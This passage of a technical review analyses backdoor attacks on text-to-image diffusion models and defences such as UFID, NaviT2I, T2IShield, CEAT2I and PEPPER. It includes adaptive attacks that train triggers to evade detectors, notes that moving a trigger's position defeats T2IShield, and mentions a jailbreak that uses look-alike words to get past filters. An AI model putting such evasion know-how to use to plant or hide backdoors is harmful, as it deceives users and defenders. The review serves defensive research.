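Guan and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that UFID looks for repeated pictures and so makes the triggered ones more varied. The attacker trains the trigger on a mixture of the target picture, Mickey Mouse, and some ordinary pictures. UFID's performance fell gradually as the share of ordinary pictures rose. The average error between the triggered pictures and Mickey Mouse then jumped above 0.15, a level at which a picture no longer resembles the target. Guan and colleagues concluded that the backdoor would stop working before the attacker escaped detection.

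This is a weak test. It used a model that generates small photographs from noise, without any prompt, and the attacker did not optimise anything against the density score. The average error also mixes successes with failures, so a trigger that yields a perfect Mickey Mouse seven times out of ten has a high average error, even though it would satisfy most attackers. An attacker who wants variety can choose a varied target such as "any bicycle", as BadT2I had already done without UFID in mind. UFID's failure on BadT2I is better evidence about its robustness than the adaptive test is.

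Xu and colleagues report no adaptive test of GrainPS. Their high scores therefore apply only to attackers unaware of the defence, and it is unknown how much of its signal an informed attacker could remove.

Zhai and colleagues went furthest. Their strongest simulated attacker knows that NaviT2I measures δ and adds it to BadT2I's training loss as a penalty:

L = L_BadT2I + α · δ(c, c′)

Here c is a clean prompt, c′ is the same prompt with the trigger, and α is now the weight of the penalty. The attacker wants the trigger to produce its patch while barely affecting the neurons. In the table, false triggering is the share of clean prompts that produce the target.

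| Weight α | FID | Attack success rate | False triggering | NaviT2I's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 13.0 | 98% | 0% | 97.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 13.1 | 100% | 0% | 95.7% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.2 | 100% | 0% | 93.6% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 15.0 | 42% | 13% | 81.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.8 | 38% | 24% | not given |
| 10⁻⁵ | 64.7 | 50% | 42% | not given |

Above these weights the model produced only noise. These results support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is ineffective, because whenever detection became much harder, the trigger worked less than half the time and image quality fell.

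The test still has gaps. The attacker minimised the raw change δ, while the detector uses a ratio that also depends on the text vectors and the other words in the prompt. The test included no weights between 10⁻⁹, where the backdoor was intact, and 10⁻⁸, where it had broken down. At 10⁻⁹ the attacker had already lowered the AUROC by three points without damaging the backdoor. The test also started from BadT2I's one-token trigger, on which NaviT2I does very well. EvilEdit would have been a harder starting point for the detector, because it lowered the AUROC to 85% without being designed to evade detection. Sui and colleagues tested DisDet more directly by training the trigger against the detector's own score.

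Zhai and colleagues also tested existing attacks whose triggers spread over several tokens, so that no single token stands out. The detection AUROC was 99.9% for the two-token trigger "mignneko" and 89.7% for the sentence "I like this photo." on MS-COCO. They explain that such a backdoor usually needs all its tokens, so hiding any one switches it off and causes a large change. The sentence trigger also activated on 7% of clean prompts, which would make an attacker easier to notice. They did not test prompts that contain the trigger twice, where hiding one copy might leave the other working.

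Finally, they tried a trigger with no fixed words, a Bible-like style of writing. The training did not converge properly, and the backdoor activated on 28.5% of triggered prompts and 16.3% of clean ones, so they gave no AUROC. They suggested that a U-Net's simple cross-attention may be unable to pick up such features, and left better attempts to future work. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack* soon contradicted that explanation by using a meaning as the trigger, with a success rate of 100%. NaviT2I flagged 12.0% of the triggered prompts and UFID 20.1%, hardly more than the 9.8% and 18.7% they flagged on a model with no backdoor.

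## 2025: re-tests on a poisoned training set, and sorting by learning speed

T2IShield, UFID, GrainPS and NaviT2I inspect prompts one at a time on a trained model. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a suspect dataset also has the training pairs, including any poisoned ones, and can watch what the model learns from them. For this setting, Gao and colleagues re-tested the main 2024 defences on poisoned training sets in 2025 and introduced CEAT2I, which sorts the pairs by how quickly the model learns them.

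### Backdoors that protect a dataset

An illustrator who releases pictures for research only may later suspect that a company has trained a commercial model on them. The company will not show its training data, but the illustrator can check by prompting the model if the dataset contains a backdoor. Before releasing the dataset, the illustrator adds a trigger to some captions and either replaces the matching pictures with a logo or stamps a small signature in their corners. If the model draws the logo or signature whenever a prompt contains the trigger, the illustrator has evidence that it was trained on the dataset. Researchers call this dataset ownership verification.

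Here the data owner planted the backdoor, and the person removing it is the infringer the owner wants to catch. Gao and colleagues therefore call the data owner the defender, and their tables list textual perturbation and T2IShield, usually defences, as "copyright evasion attacks", the source of the "CEA" in CEAT2I.

An infringer faces the same technical problem as an honest developer who has collected a poisoned dataset. Both want a model that has learned only from the clean pairs.

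The two cases differ in how many poisoned pairs to expect. An owner can watermark as much of the dataset as they like, and Gao and colleagues poisoned 20% of the pairs in their main experiments. An attacker who slips pairs into a collection scraped from the web usually controls a much smaller share, which leaves less for a sorting method to detect.

The infringer also needs to remove the backdoor more thoroughly, because the data owner can keep trying prompts, and a single image of Hello Kitty from a prompt for a dragon is hard to explain away. If 3% of triggered prompts still produce the target, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

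### Four backdoors, three collections

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 100 epochs on each of three small captioned collections. One contains Pokémon. The other two go by their uploaders' names, Ossaili (architecture, judging by its file name) and Pranked03 (flowers). The four backdoors were:

- BadT2I with a patch as the target, triggered by the word "university"
- BadT2I with a global target, also triggered by "university"
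- Rickrolling, triggered by a foreign character that looks like an o
- VillanDiffusion, triggered by "mignneko"

The target for the last three was a cartoon cat filling the picture. The original Rickrolling attack modifies the text encoder, which a data owner cannot do to somebody else's model. In this test, the name must mean only that the poisoned captions contained Rickrolling's kind of trigger, so this backdoor differs from the one in the 2024 experiments.

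Gao and colleagues also adapted two methods designed to repair classifiers. For Anti-Backdoor Learning, they trained the model for 10 epochs, isolated the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss and made the model unlearn them. Neural Attention Distillation, from 2021, trains a copy of the backdoored model on pairs that the developer knows to be clean, then trains the backdoored model to imitate the copy. Gao and colleagues supplied 5% of the data as known clean pairs, which an infringer would not normally have.

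The table gives the average attack success rate over the four backdoors.

| Removal method | Pokémon | Ossaili | Pranked03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 89.2% | 93.3% | 77.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 46.3% | 93.9% | 57.2% |
| Textual perturbation | 73.5% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| T2IShield | 14.1% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| CEAT2I | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

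Anti-Backdoor Learning did little to weaken the backdoors and badly damaged the model on Pokémon, where the similarity between generated and real pictures fell from 89.7 to 77.6, the largest drop of any method. Neural Attention Distillation was inconsistent. It cut the patch backdoor to 17.8% on Pokémon, better than T2IShield's 25.8%, but left it at 82.9% on Ossaili.

### Why textual perturbation did better in its own paper

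In their 2024 paper, Chew and colleagues had cut the success rates of six triggers to between 0% and 30%. In the 2025 re-test, the average success rate never fell below 73%, and the patch backdoor worked slightly more often with the defence than without it on all three collections. The two experiments differ in nearly every important respect.

| | Chew and colleagues (2024) | Gao and colleagues (2025) |
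|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling's trigger | an Oriya and an Armenian letter | the Oriya digit zero |
| How they planted Rickrolling | retrained text encoder | poisoned pairs |
| Settings of the defence | chosen separately for each attack | "default" |
| Judge of the pictures | a pre-trained CLIP model | a classifier trained for each target |
| Rickrolling with the defence | 0% | 60.1%, 80.7%, 95.6% |
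| "Mignneko" with the defence | 30% | 70.2%, 95.2%, 92.2% |

The Rickrolling result depends mostly on the dictionary of look-alike characters, which offers only English letters as replacements. The character in the re-test is a numeral, Oriya Digit Zero. The dictionary came from codebox's *Homoglyphs* (2015), a free list that extends an official Unicode table of easily confused characters. The numeral may be missing from that list, or it may count as a look-alike of 0, which the dictionary would not offer because it is not a letter. Gao and colleagues may also have left the dictionary out, since they describe the method only as random changes to words and letters.

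The dictionary almost certainly did not catch this trigger. If it had, the success rate would have been close to zero, as in *Trigger without Trace*. The random steps are a poor substitute, because a one-character word has no letters to swap.

The settings probably explain much of the rest. Gao and colleagues used the defence's default settings "stated in their original paper", but that paper gives no single default and no settings for BadT2I. "Mignneko" is the only trigger that both teams tested. Chew and colleagues' 30% came from a program set to alter every word. If it altered only half the words and the altered triggers still worked 30% of the time, the success rate would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, not far from the 70.2% on Pokémon.

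The same calculation puts the altered share at only about 7% for Ossaili and 11% for Pranked03. A program with fixed settings should alter the same word about equally often in every collection, so the models trained on buildings and flowers may have responded more readily to misspelled triggers. Pictures from clean prompts lost only 0.5 to 1.9 points of similarity to the real pictures, which also fits a program that altered few words.

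The scoring matters less. A classifier trained specifically on Hello Kitty may recognise a distorted version that a general CLIP model would miss, which would raise the 2025 rates somewhat. But it rarely classified ordinary pictures as Hello Kitty, since three of the models repaired by CEAT2I scored 0.0%.

Individual figures in the re-test also seem noisy. When Gao and colleagues moved the triggers from the start of the captions to random positions, Rickrolling's success rate after textual perturbation rose from 60.1% to 90.3%, while the patch backdoor's fell from 90.8% to 64.6%. The program does not use a word's position, so its design does not explain such large changes in opposite directions.

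### Small patches and moving triggers

T2IShield had by far the best results of the older methods, but it was weaker against local targets. Gao and colleagues plotted the attention maps for prompts with the trigger "[T]" and targets of different sizes, then computed T2IShield's two scores. Both scores dropped well below clean-prompt values when the target filled the picture. They stayed within 0.1 of those values when the target was a small patch, because a trigger that controls only one corner can work without taking over the attention of the other words.

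The next table shows how well T2IShield detected the poisoned captions and how often each backdoor still worked afterwards. Each cell gives the values for Pokémon, Ossaili and Pranked03, in that order.

| Backdoor | Detection accuracy | Attack success rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | 45.5%, 55.8%, 43.6% | 25.8%, 14.9%, 18.9% |
| BadT2I, global | 80.5%, 77.8%, 73.8% | 7.6%, 9.3%, 2.3% |
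| Rickrolling | 70.2%, 60.2%, 40.6% | 12.2%, 10.5%, 20.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 75.3%, 75.2%, 74.6% | 10.8%, 10.2%, 6.4% |

The patch was the hardest target to detect on Pokémon and Ossaili. On Pranked03, Rickrolling was the hardest, although its target filled the whole picture. T2IShield's norm test had detected Rickrolling best in 2024, but the version tested then altered the text encoder, and poisoned pairs alone would probably not produce such uniform attention maps.

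Poor detection did not prevent removal, because T2IShield needs to find a trigger only once. Size does not fully explain the results either. With 30% of the pairs poisoned instead of 20%, the patch was the backdoor that T2IShield removed best, down to 5.6%.

The trigger's position made a larger difference. By default, Gao and colleagues put it at the start of each poisoned caption. When they placed it at random in the Pokémon captions, the average success rate after T2IShield rose from 14.1% to 47.1%, even though the backdoors themselves worked slightly less often. The rates for the four backdoors ranged from 40% to 59%.

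A likely explanation is that CLIP's text encoder processes captions from left to right, so each word's vector depends only on that word and those before it. A trigger at the start can change every vector in the caption, and so all the attention maps, whereas a trigger near the end leaves most of the vectors unchanged, so the corresponding maps are less likely to converge.

The quality scores fit this account. T2IShield lowered similarity on clean prompts by 6.6 points when triggers were at the start, but by 0.8 when they were in random positions, probably because it found fewer triggers and so edited the model less. A data owner who wants to evade T2IShield therefore doesn't need a sophisticated trigger, since varying the position of an ordinary one in the captions already restores half of the watermark.

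### How CEAT2I works

Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, CEAT2I starts from the idea that a model learns poisoned pairs faster than clean ones, but it measures changes inside the model instead of the loss. Gao and colleagues describe three stages.

**Sorting the pairs.** The developer fine-tunes the model on the full dataset, poisoned pairs included, and keeps a copy from epoch 30 of 100. The program then gives the original model and this copy the same noisy picture z_t, the same step t and the same text vectors c. For each layer i of the denoiser, it measures how far the layer's output has moved:

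Lᵢ = ‖fᵢ(z_t, t, c) − f′ᵢ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where fᵢ is the output in the original model and f′ᵢ the output in the copy. The program normalises the scores within each layer, because some layers produce much larger numbers than others. Every layer in which a pair's normalised score exceeds 0.4 casts a vote against that pair, and a pair with more than 15 votes counts as poisoned. A clean picture that happens to shake up five layers violently therefore stays on the clean side, while a poisoned pair that moves 20 layers moderately does not.

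A poisoned pair plausibly changes the model more than a clean pair does because a fifth of the dataset links the same word to the same cat, so their updates push the weights in the same direction. Each clean pair teaches the model something slightly different. Detection improved up to epoch 30 and then worsened, presumably because the model had by then learned the clean pairs too.

Comparing two models on the same input also avoids much of the randomness in the diffusion loss, because both models are evaluated with the same noise sample.

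**Finding the trigger.** The program takes the fully trained model and removes one token at a time from each suspect caption. For the caption without token k, whose text vectors are c₋ₖ, it measures

Dₖ = ‖g(z_t, t, c) − g(z_t, t, c₋ₖ)‖²

where g is the output of the second-to-last convolutional layer. Within each caption it marks the tokens whose D exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation. The token marked most often across all suspect captions is the trigger.

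If the tokens "university", "green", "small" and "dragon" have values of 9, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so only "university" exceeds the threshold of 6.9. In another caption "dragon" might also exceed the threshold, but it occurs in few captions, while "university" occurs in every poisoned one.

The threshold also limits how long a trigger can be and still be detected. When all of a trigger's tokens have the same high value and the other tokens have zero, the trigger stands out only if it makes up less than half of the caption. For short triggers, Gao and colleagues report 100% accuracy for all four backdoors on all three collections, counting only pairs that the first stage had already flagged.

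**Erasing the trigger.** The last stage resembles UCE, the concept editing method that T2IShield's inventors had tried. For each of the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v, it finds the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_w ‖W c_w − v_w‖² + Σ_b ‖W c_b − W_ori c_b‖²

where c_w are the vectors of the triggered captions, c_b those of the clean captions, and W_ori the matrix in the original model before any fine-tuning. The vector v_w is the original matrix's output for the same caption with the trigger deleted. T2IShield turns the trigger into an empty prompt, whereas this edit makes a triggered caption behave like the rest of its own words.

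Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution without any training:

W = (Σ_w v_w c_wᵀ + Σ_b W_ori c_b c_bᵀ) · (Σ_w c_w c_wᵀ + Σ_b c_b c_bᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose text vectors have two entries, the second of which is 1 if the trigger is present, and W_ori = (2, 1). A clean caption c_b = (1, 0) gives an output of 2. The triggered version c_w = (1, 1) would give 3, but its desired output is also 2. The first bracket is then 2 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (4, 2). The inverse of the second bracket has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the product is W = (2, 0). The new matrix keeps the original weight of 2 on the first entry and gives the trigger a weight of 0.

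The solution does not contain the fine-tuned version of W. The edit discards what these matrices learned during fine-tuning and restores the original ones with the trigger disconnected, so anything new the model has learned must be in its other layers. The method therefore tolerates sorting mistakes. If the first stage puts a poisoned caption among the clean ones, the edit ties that caption to the output of the original model, which never had a backdoor. An experiment with the original W_k and W_v and no erased trigger would show how much of the success comes from restoring these matrices alone.

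### What CEAT2I achieved, and at what price

With CEAT2I, between 0% and 4.6% of triggered prompts still activated the backdoor in the twelve main tests. On clean prompts, similarity to real pictures fell by at most 1.7 points. The trigger's position had little effect, and an average of 2.5% of triggered prompts still worked on Pokémon when triggers were placed at random.

CEAT2I was less thorough when more pairs were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 30%, all four backdoors worked every time before removal. CEAT2I cut their success rate to 6.9% on average, but only to 9.7% for the patch, where T2IShield cut it to 5.6%. At 10%, CEAT2I's average was 3.0%, but the results for that rate look odd. Without any removal, each backdoor's success rate is exactly 9.6 points below its value at 20%, and after textual perturbation each is 20.3 or 20.4 points below. Four separately trained models would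 not normally agree so closely, so the 10% results deserve little weight. The main table has no such pattern.

Gao and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation, though it seems small compared with training. Training for 100 epochs on the 833 Pokémon pictures takes about 83,000 runs of the denoiser. Sorting takes two runs per image-caption pair, and removing ten tokens, one at a time, from each of 167 poisoned captions takes fewer than 2,000 runs if the program tests each caption at a single noise level.

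The damage to the model's vocabulary may be greater, since the model presumably loses the ordinary meaning of "university", as it would lose "coffee" with T2IShield. The similarity score would reflect this only if the clean test captions contained the word.

Every dataset in the experiments contained a watermark, so the results do not show how CEAT2I treats a dataset without one. Normalising within each layer ranks the pairs against one another, so some pairs will always rank highest. If enough of them passed the vote, CEAT2I would look for a nonexistent trigger and might erase an ordinary word.

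### What "detection accuracy" measures

Gao and colleagues compare the first stages of three methods by "detection accuracy". Their averages over the four backdoors are:

| Method | Pokémon | Ossaili | Pranked03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 22.3% | 20.5% | 28.1% |
| T2IShield | 67.9% | 67.3% | 58.2% |
| CEAT2I | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

They do not define the term, and it cannot have its usual meaning, the share of all pairs that a method sorts correctly. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags 5% of the pairs when 20% are poisoned. Even if every flagged pair were clean, it would have sorted 75% of all pairs correctly, but the reported figures range from 18.5% to 38.4%. The figures cannot be recall either, because flagging 5% of the pairs can find at most a quarter of the poisoned ones, and three of the figures are above 30%.

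Precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, fits the figures well. Flagging pairs at random would give a precision equal to the poisoning rate, 20%, and nine of Anti-Backdoor Learning's twelve figures are within 1.5 points of that. F1 is also arithmetically possible, since here it would be 0.4 times the precision, but then the cluster around 20% would be a coincidence.

On the likelier reading, Anti-Backdoor Learning did no better than chance in most of the tests. That would explain the damage on Pokémon, since about four fifths of the pairs it unlearned there would have been clean. It did somewhat better on the patch for two collections and on Rickrolling for Pranked03, where its figures were 30.7% to 38.4%.

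The meaning of T2IShield's 45.5% for the patch on Pokémon also depends on the metric. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* uses the same phrase, "detection accuracy", for a test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts, where guessing gives 50% and 45.5% would be worse than chance. As precision on a set where a fifth of the pairs are poisoned, 45.5% is more than twice the 20% expected from guessing.

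CEAT2I's precision does not account for any poisoned pairs it missed. A method that correctly flagged a single pair and no others would score 100%. The final success rates show that CEAT2I found enough pairs to identify the trigger, though that may not take many.

Gao and colleagues chose the two voting thresholds and the epoch by comparing detection accuracy on the Pokémon collection, which requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. An infringer would not know this, but the same values worked nearly as well on the other two collections.

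### A trigger designed to hide

Gao and colleagues also considered a data owner who knows about CEAT2I and wants to keep the watermark. Such an owner would look for a trigger that changes the model's internal features as little as possible. In their simulation, the owner fine-tunes a model on the clean Pokémon collection, then runs 10,000 optimisation steps to search for four tokens that, when added to ordinary captions, minimise the difference between the features of the original and fine-tuned models.

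The resulting trigger worked on 97.8% of triggered prompts before removal and on 3.4% after CEAT2I. The similarity score on clean prompts was 88.8 before and 89.2 after. Gao and colleagues suggest the probable reason is that the owner had tuned the trigger on a surrogate, a stand-in for the infringer's model, and it transferred poorly. The 2023 paper on Adaptively Splitting Dataset, a defence for classifiers, has the same first author and gives the same explanation for its adaptive test result.

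Poor transfer is possible, but the experiment does not test for it. Showing it would require measuring the feature change on both models and finding that the trigger stays hidden on the surrogate but stands out on the infringer's. Transfer should also be easier here than in most settings, because the owner has the exact dataset and the infringer probably starts from a public model that the owner can also download.

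A simpler explanation is that the owner optimised the wrong thing. The search used a surrogate that had seen only clean pairs and so had never learned to link any trigger to a target. It found four tokens that barely disturb such a model, but CEAT2I detects the change that comes from training on poisoned pairs. Even a trigger that barely disturbs a clean model has to cause a large change during that training if the model is to draw Hello Kitty in response to it.

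The final success rate also doesn't show how well each stage worked. If the trigger had cut the share of poisoned pairs that CEAT2I detects from nearly all to a third, the program would still have had dozens of captions in which the same four tokens stood out, and would have erased those tokens just as well. A success rate of 3.4% is therefore possible even if the trigger largely defeated the detector.

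A stronger test would simulate the infringer's training on the poisoned dataset and adjust the trigger against the vote that CEAT2I actually takes, much as Sui and colleagues trained their trigger against DisDet's score. It would let the owner change the target as well as the trigger, because the size of the feature change depends on how much the model has to learn. The test would cover more than one dataset and low poisoning rates, and would report the first stage's recall, the second stage's accuracy and the final success rate separately. It would also vary the words between poisoned captions, because the second stage counts recurring tokens and so assumes that every poisoned caption contains the same words.

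## Late 2025: rewriting the prompt to leave the affected region

CEAT2I needs the training data, so it can't help a user who can only type prompts. That user can still alter the prompt. In 2024, Chew and colleagues proposed random changes, on the assumption that an attack moves the trigger away from the words it used to resemble and so leaves those words safe as replacements. A year later, they published a counterexample. After EvilEdit had tied "beautiful cat" to a zebra, they typed "pretty neko" (neko is Japanese for cat), and the model still drew a zebra.

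The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 experiments did not include EvilEdit. Textual Inversion gives the trigger its own dictionary entry and leaves all other words unchanged, whereas EvilEdit changes matrices that every word passes through.

### How a backdoor spreads to neighbouring words

Some simple algebra makes the zebra unsurprising. The smallest edit to a matrix W that gives the trigger's vector c_t a new output v is

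W′ = W + (v − W c_t) c_tᵀ / ‖c_t‖²

For any other vector c, the edited matrix then gives

W′c = W c + (v − W c_t) · (c_tᵀc / ‖c_t‖²)

The first bracket is the displacement from cat to zebra, and the second measures how much c overlaps with the trigger. If "pretty neko" had a vector as long as the trigger's and a hypothetical cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, it would receive 90% of the displacement. An attacker can add terms that keep chosen words from being affected, as the set P does in UCE's formula, but cannot list every paraphrase.

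"Pretty neko" is one example. *Nightshade* (2023) reports measurements for a slightly different attack, which lets artists poison pictures so that a model trained on them misdraws an ordinary concept, for instance by drawing cats for "dog". The concept itself is the trigger. The table shows how often the attack worked on Stable Diffusion XL for concepts at various straight-line distances from the poisoned one, measured between their text vectors.

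| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this band | 100 poisoned pairs | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The attack worked almost as well on synonyms such as "puppy" and "hound", which lie close to "dog", as on "dog" itself. A safe replacement has to come from much further away, and the affected region grows with more poisoned pairs. Even a distant replacement may not be safe. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled "a painting by Michael Whelan". Whelan is a fantasy artist, but his name does not have to lie near that phrase.

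### Drift around the target

Attacks on the text encoder cause a different kind of spread. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, compared a clean text encoder with a backdoored one on prompts that contain no trigger. Their semantic drift score for a prompt x is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_bd(x) are the vectors from the two encoders. A score of 0 means that the direction of the vector has not changed.

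They used the variant of Rickrolling that changes one attribute of the picture. For a black-and-white target, they wrote 120 prompts asking for that style in different words ("grayscale photo", "monochrome photo") and 120 matched prompts with neutral words such as "photo". The style prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the neutral ones on average. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and 1.50 for a backdoor with a dog as its target. These ratios somewhat overstate the effect because the neutral prompts hardly moved, which makes the denominator small.

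The backdoored model also followed some style prompts less closely. Asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", it produced a colour one. An independent CLIP model's score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell by 0.10 for some style prompts, about a third of its usual value, but barely changed for the neutral prompts. General quality checks miss this because few captions in a standard test set ask for black and white.

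Chen and Zhu's explanation starts from the two goals of the attacker's training, which pulls triggered prompts towards the target and holds clean prompts still. The target itself moves little, and the space around it absorbs the distortion. To check this, they took a prompt x₀ and M close variants xᵢ and measured

g(x₀) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖

with Δf(x) = f_bd(x) − f_clean(x). (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A large g means that a small change of wording causes a large change in drift. It was higher for style prompts than for neutral ones, and the drift of neighbouring style prompts lay mostly along two directions.

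The evidence for objects is much weaker. With the dog as the target, the match between pictures and prompts did not fall significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to severe failures among the worst cases, but at the fifth percentile the loss was 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for the others, and at the first percentile the other prompts lost more. Textual Inversion caused almost no drift. Chen and Zhu did not test attacks on the denoiser.

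This drift occurs around the target, whereas "pretty neko" is a neighbour of the trigger. The drift therefore supports the idea that backdoors spread, but it does not explain the zebra. It also limits any defence that changes only the prompt, because someone who asks for a black-and-white photograph has typed no trigger, and a reworded request still goes through the damaged encoder.

### Rewriting by appearance

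PEPPER asks a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite each prompt as a slightly longer sentence using "sensory synonyms". These are words for things that look alike in a picture but have different meanings, such as "watermelon juice" for "blood". The idea comes from PGJ, a 2025 jailbreaking method that used such substitutions to get forbidden pictures past a generator's safeguards.

Chew and colleagues illustrate the defence with VillanDiffusion's trigger "latte coffee":

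1. In a clean model, "latte coffee", its close synonyms and the looser phrase "beige beverage" all produce a picture of something like coffee.
2. The attack captures "latte coffee" and the phrases around it, which now produce the attacker's picture.
3. The language model replaces the phrase with "beige beverage". This could equally mean tea with milk, so it should lie outside the captured region.
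4. The image model draws a pale brown drink, roughly what the user wanted.

Nothing in the procedure measures the distance in step 3. The language model has no access to the image model's text encoder, so it has to guess which phrases lie far apart in it. Keeping the picture the same also works against distance, because CLIP's text encoder was trained to place captions near the pictures they describe, so two phrases that evoke the same picture will tend to end up close together.

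The language model also lengthens the prompt with small details, such as sunlight or a background object, because Chew and colleagues had noticed that several backdoors work poorly in long prompts.

They tested nine triggers in short and long prompts. The short prompts follow the template "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones are 100 MS-COCO captions with the trigger added. The table gives the attack success rates, measured with CLIP.

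| Attack and trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER | Long, UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 55% |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% | 7% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
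| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% | 23% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

### Why long prompts weaken some backdoors

Even without a defence, EvilEdit worked every time on short prompts and almost never on long ones. Chew and colleagues attribute this to the softmax in cross-attention, which makes each image region's weights over the prompt's M tokens sum to one. If the weight is split equally, each token gets 1/M, so a trigger's share falls from 20% in a five-token prompt to 5% in a twenty-token prompt.

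However, Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to the same number of tokens, so M does not grow with the caption. Dilution can happen only if real words attract more attention than the padding they replace. Backdoor training can also make the trigger dominate attention, as in VillanDiffusion, where the trigger took over the other words' attention maps. The trigger "latte coffee" worked in every long prompt.

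The two settings also differ in the role of the trigger. It is the subject of the picture in the short prompts, but in the long ones it is often tacked onto an unrelated caption, as in "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car". A model given such a prompt may draw the man and no car, leaving the backdoor nothing to replace. Separating this effect from that of length would require checking how often a clean model draws the tacked-on object, or putting the trigger where a caption would naturally have it, as in a sentence about a beautiful cat asleep on a sofa.

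Attacks triggered by words within the sentence survive long prompts. Nightshade still worked more than 80% of the time on 20 prompts of over 30 words with the poisoned concept as the subject. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which plants several backdoors in one model, includes example pictures of detailed scenes where the target replaces the original object and the rest stays largely intact. VillanDiffusion's "latte" trigger also kept working when Li and colleagues wove it into varied sentences. The length effect is therefore probably real for some attacks, but the drop to 0% and 2% overstates it.

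It still changes how to interpret the earlier experiments. EvilEdit achieved its 100% success rate on short prompts about the trigger object, which is little evidence of what happens when a user mentions a beautiful cat in passing. The rate does apply to anyone who chooses the prompt, such as a dataset owner checking for a watermark, who can type "a photo of" and the trigger.

Detection recall can also mislead when a backdoor fails on most triggered prompts, because it falls when a detector misses prompts that did no harm. Zhai and colleagues avoided this for EvilEdit by discarding the prompts on which the backdoor failed. Studies that keep such prompts tend to make detectors look worse on weak attacks, which may explain part of the wide spread in reported detection rates for EvilEdit.

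### What the rewriting itself achieves

EvilEdit's success rates of 3% and 1% on long prompts don't show that PEPPER works, since they were no higher without it. Short prompts are a better test, and on those PEPPER cut the rate for "mb pen" from 100% to 1% but left "beautiful cat" at 32%.

PEPPER's clearest success was against the two text-side attacks, Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, whose success rate was 1% or less in both settings. Sensory synonyms may not have contributed much to this result. A language model writing an English sentence is unlikely to reproduce an Oriya letter, and it dropped "[V]" entirely from a caption about a bathroom sink. Textual Inversion's "beautiful car" trigger stops working as soon as the exact phrase disappears. An ordinary paraphrase would probably have worked as well, but Chew and colleagues compared PEPPER with paraphrasing on only one EvilEdit trigger.

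On that trigger, "mb pen", the attack's success rate stayed at 100% when a program replaced a tenth, half or all of the words with synonyms, and also after simple paraphrasing. PEPPER reduced it to 1%. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that plain rewording stays inside the captured region. Another possibility is that "mb" has no synonym, so a program or a cautious paraphraser kept it.

PEPPER's worst failure is on "latte coffee", even though that trigger is also the method's showcase. PEPPER left it at 81% on long prompts and 100% on short ones, possibly because the rewrites stayed too close to the trigger's meaning. For one caption about a stone tower followed by "latte coffee", GPT-4.1 wrote about "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which is nearly a dictionary definition of a latte and much closer in meaning than "beige beverage". UFID stopped this trigger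 completely, in line with its earlier good results on VillanDiffusion.

### Combining defences, and the price in FID

PEPPER's output is an ordinary caption, so another defence can take it as input. With UFID added, the attack success rate for the trigger "latte coffee" on long prompts fell from 81% to 9%, and no other trigger exceeded 6%. Adding T2IShield instead helped less, leaving "latte coffee" at 52%.

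Chew and colleagues write that the combinations consistently improve on the original defences. This is mostly true, but UFID alone had an attack success rate of 0% for "latte coffee", and T2IShield alone held the same trigger to 66% on short prompts, compared with 100% for the combination. Chew and colleagues also report a success rate of zero for UFID with PEPPER on every short-prompt test. This is true when GPT-4o judges the pictures, but the rates measured with CLIP were 30% for "beautiful cat" and 12% for VillanDiffusion's "[V]".

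The choice of judge matters more than PEPPER's human check suggests. Three people looked at 200 pictures from rewritten long prompts, and CLIP's labels matched their majority verdict 99% of the time. But going by PEPPER's average success rate, only about 12% of such pictures contain a target, so labelling every picture "no target" would have matched about 88% of the time. On short prompts, CLIP and GPT-4o sometimes gave very different results. For "beautiful cat" with UFID alone, the success rate was 99% when judged by CLIP and 11% when judged by GPT-4o.

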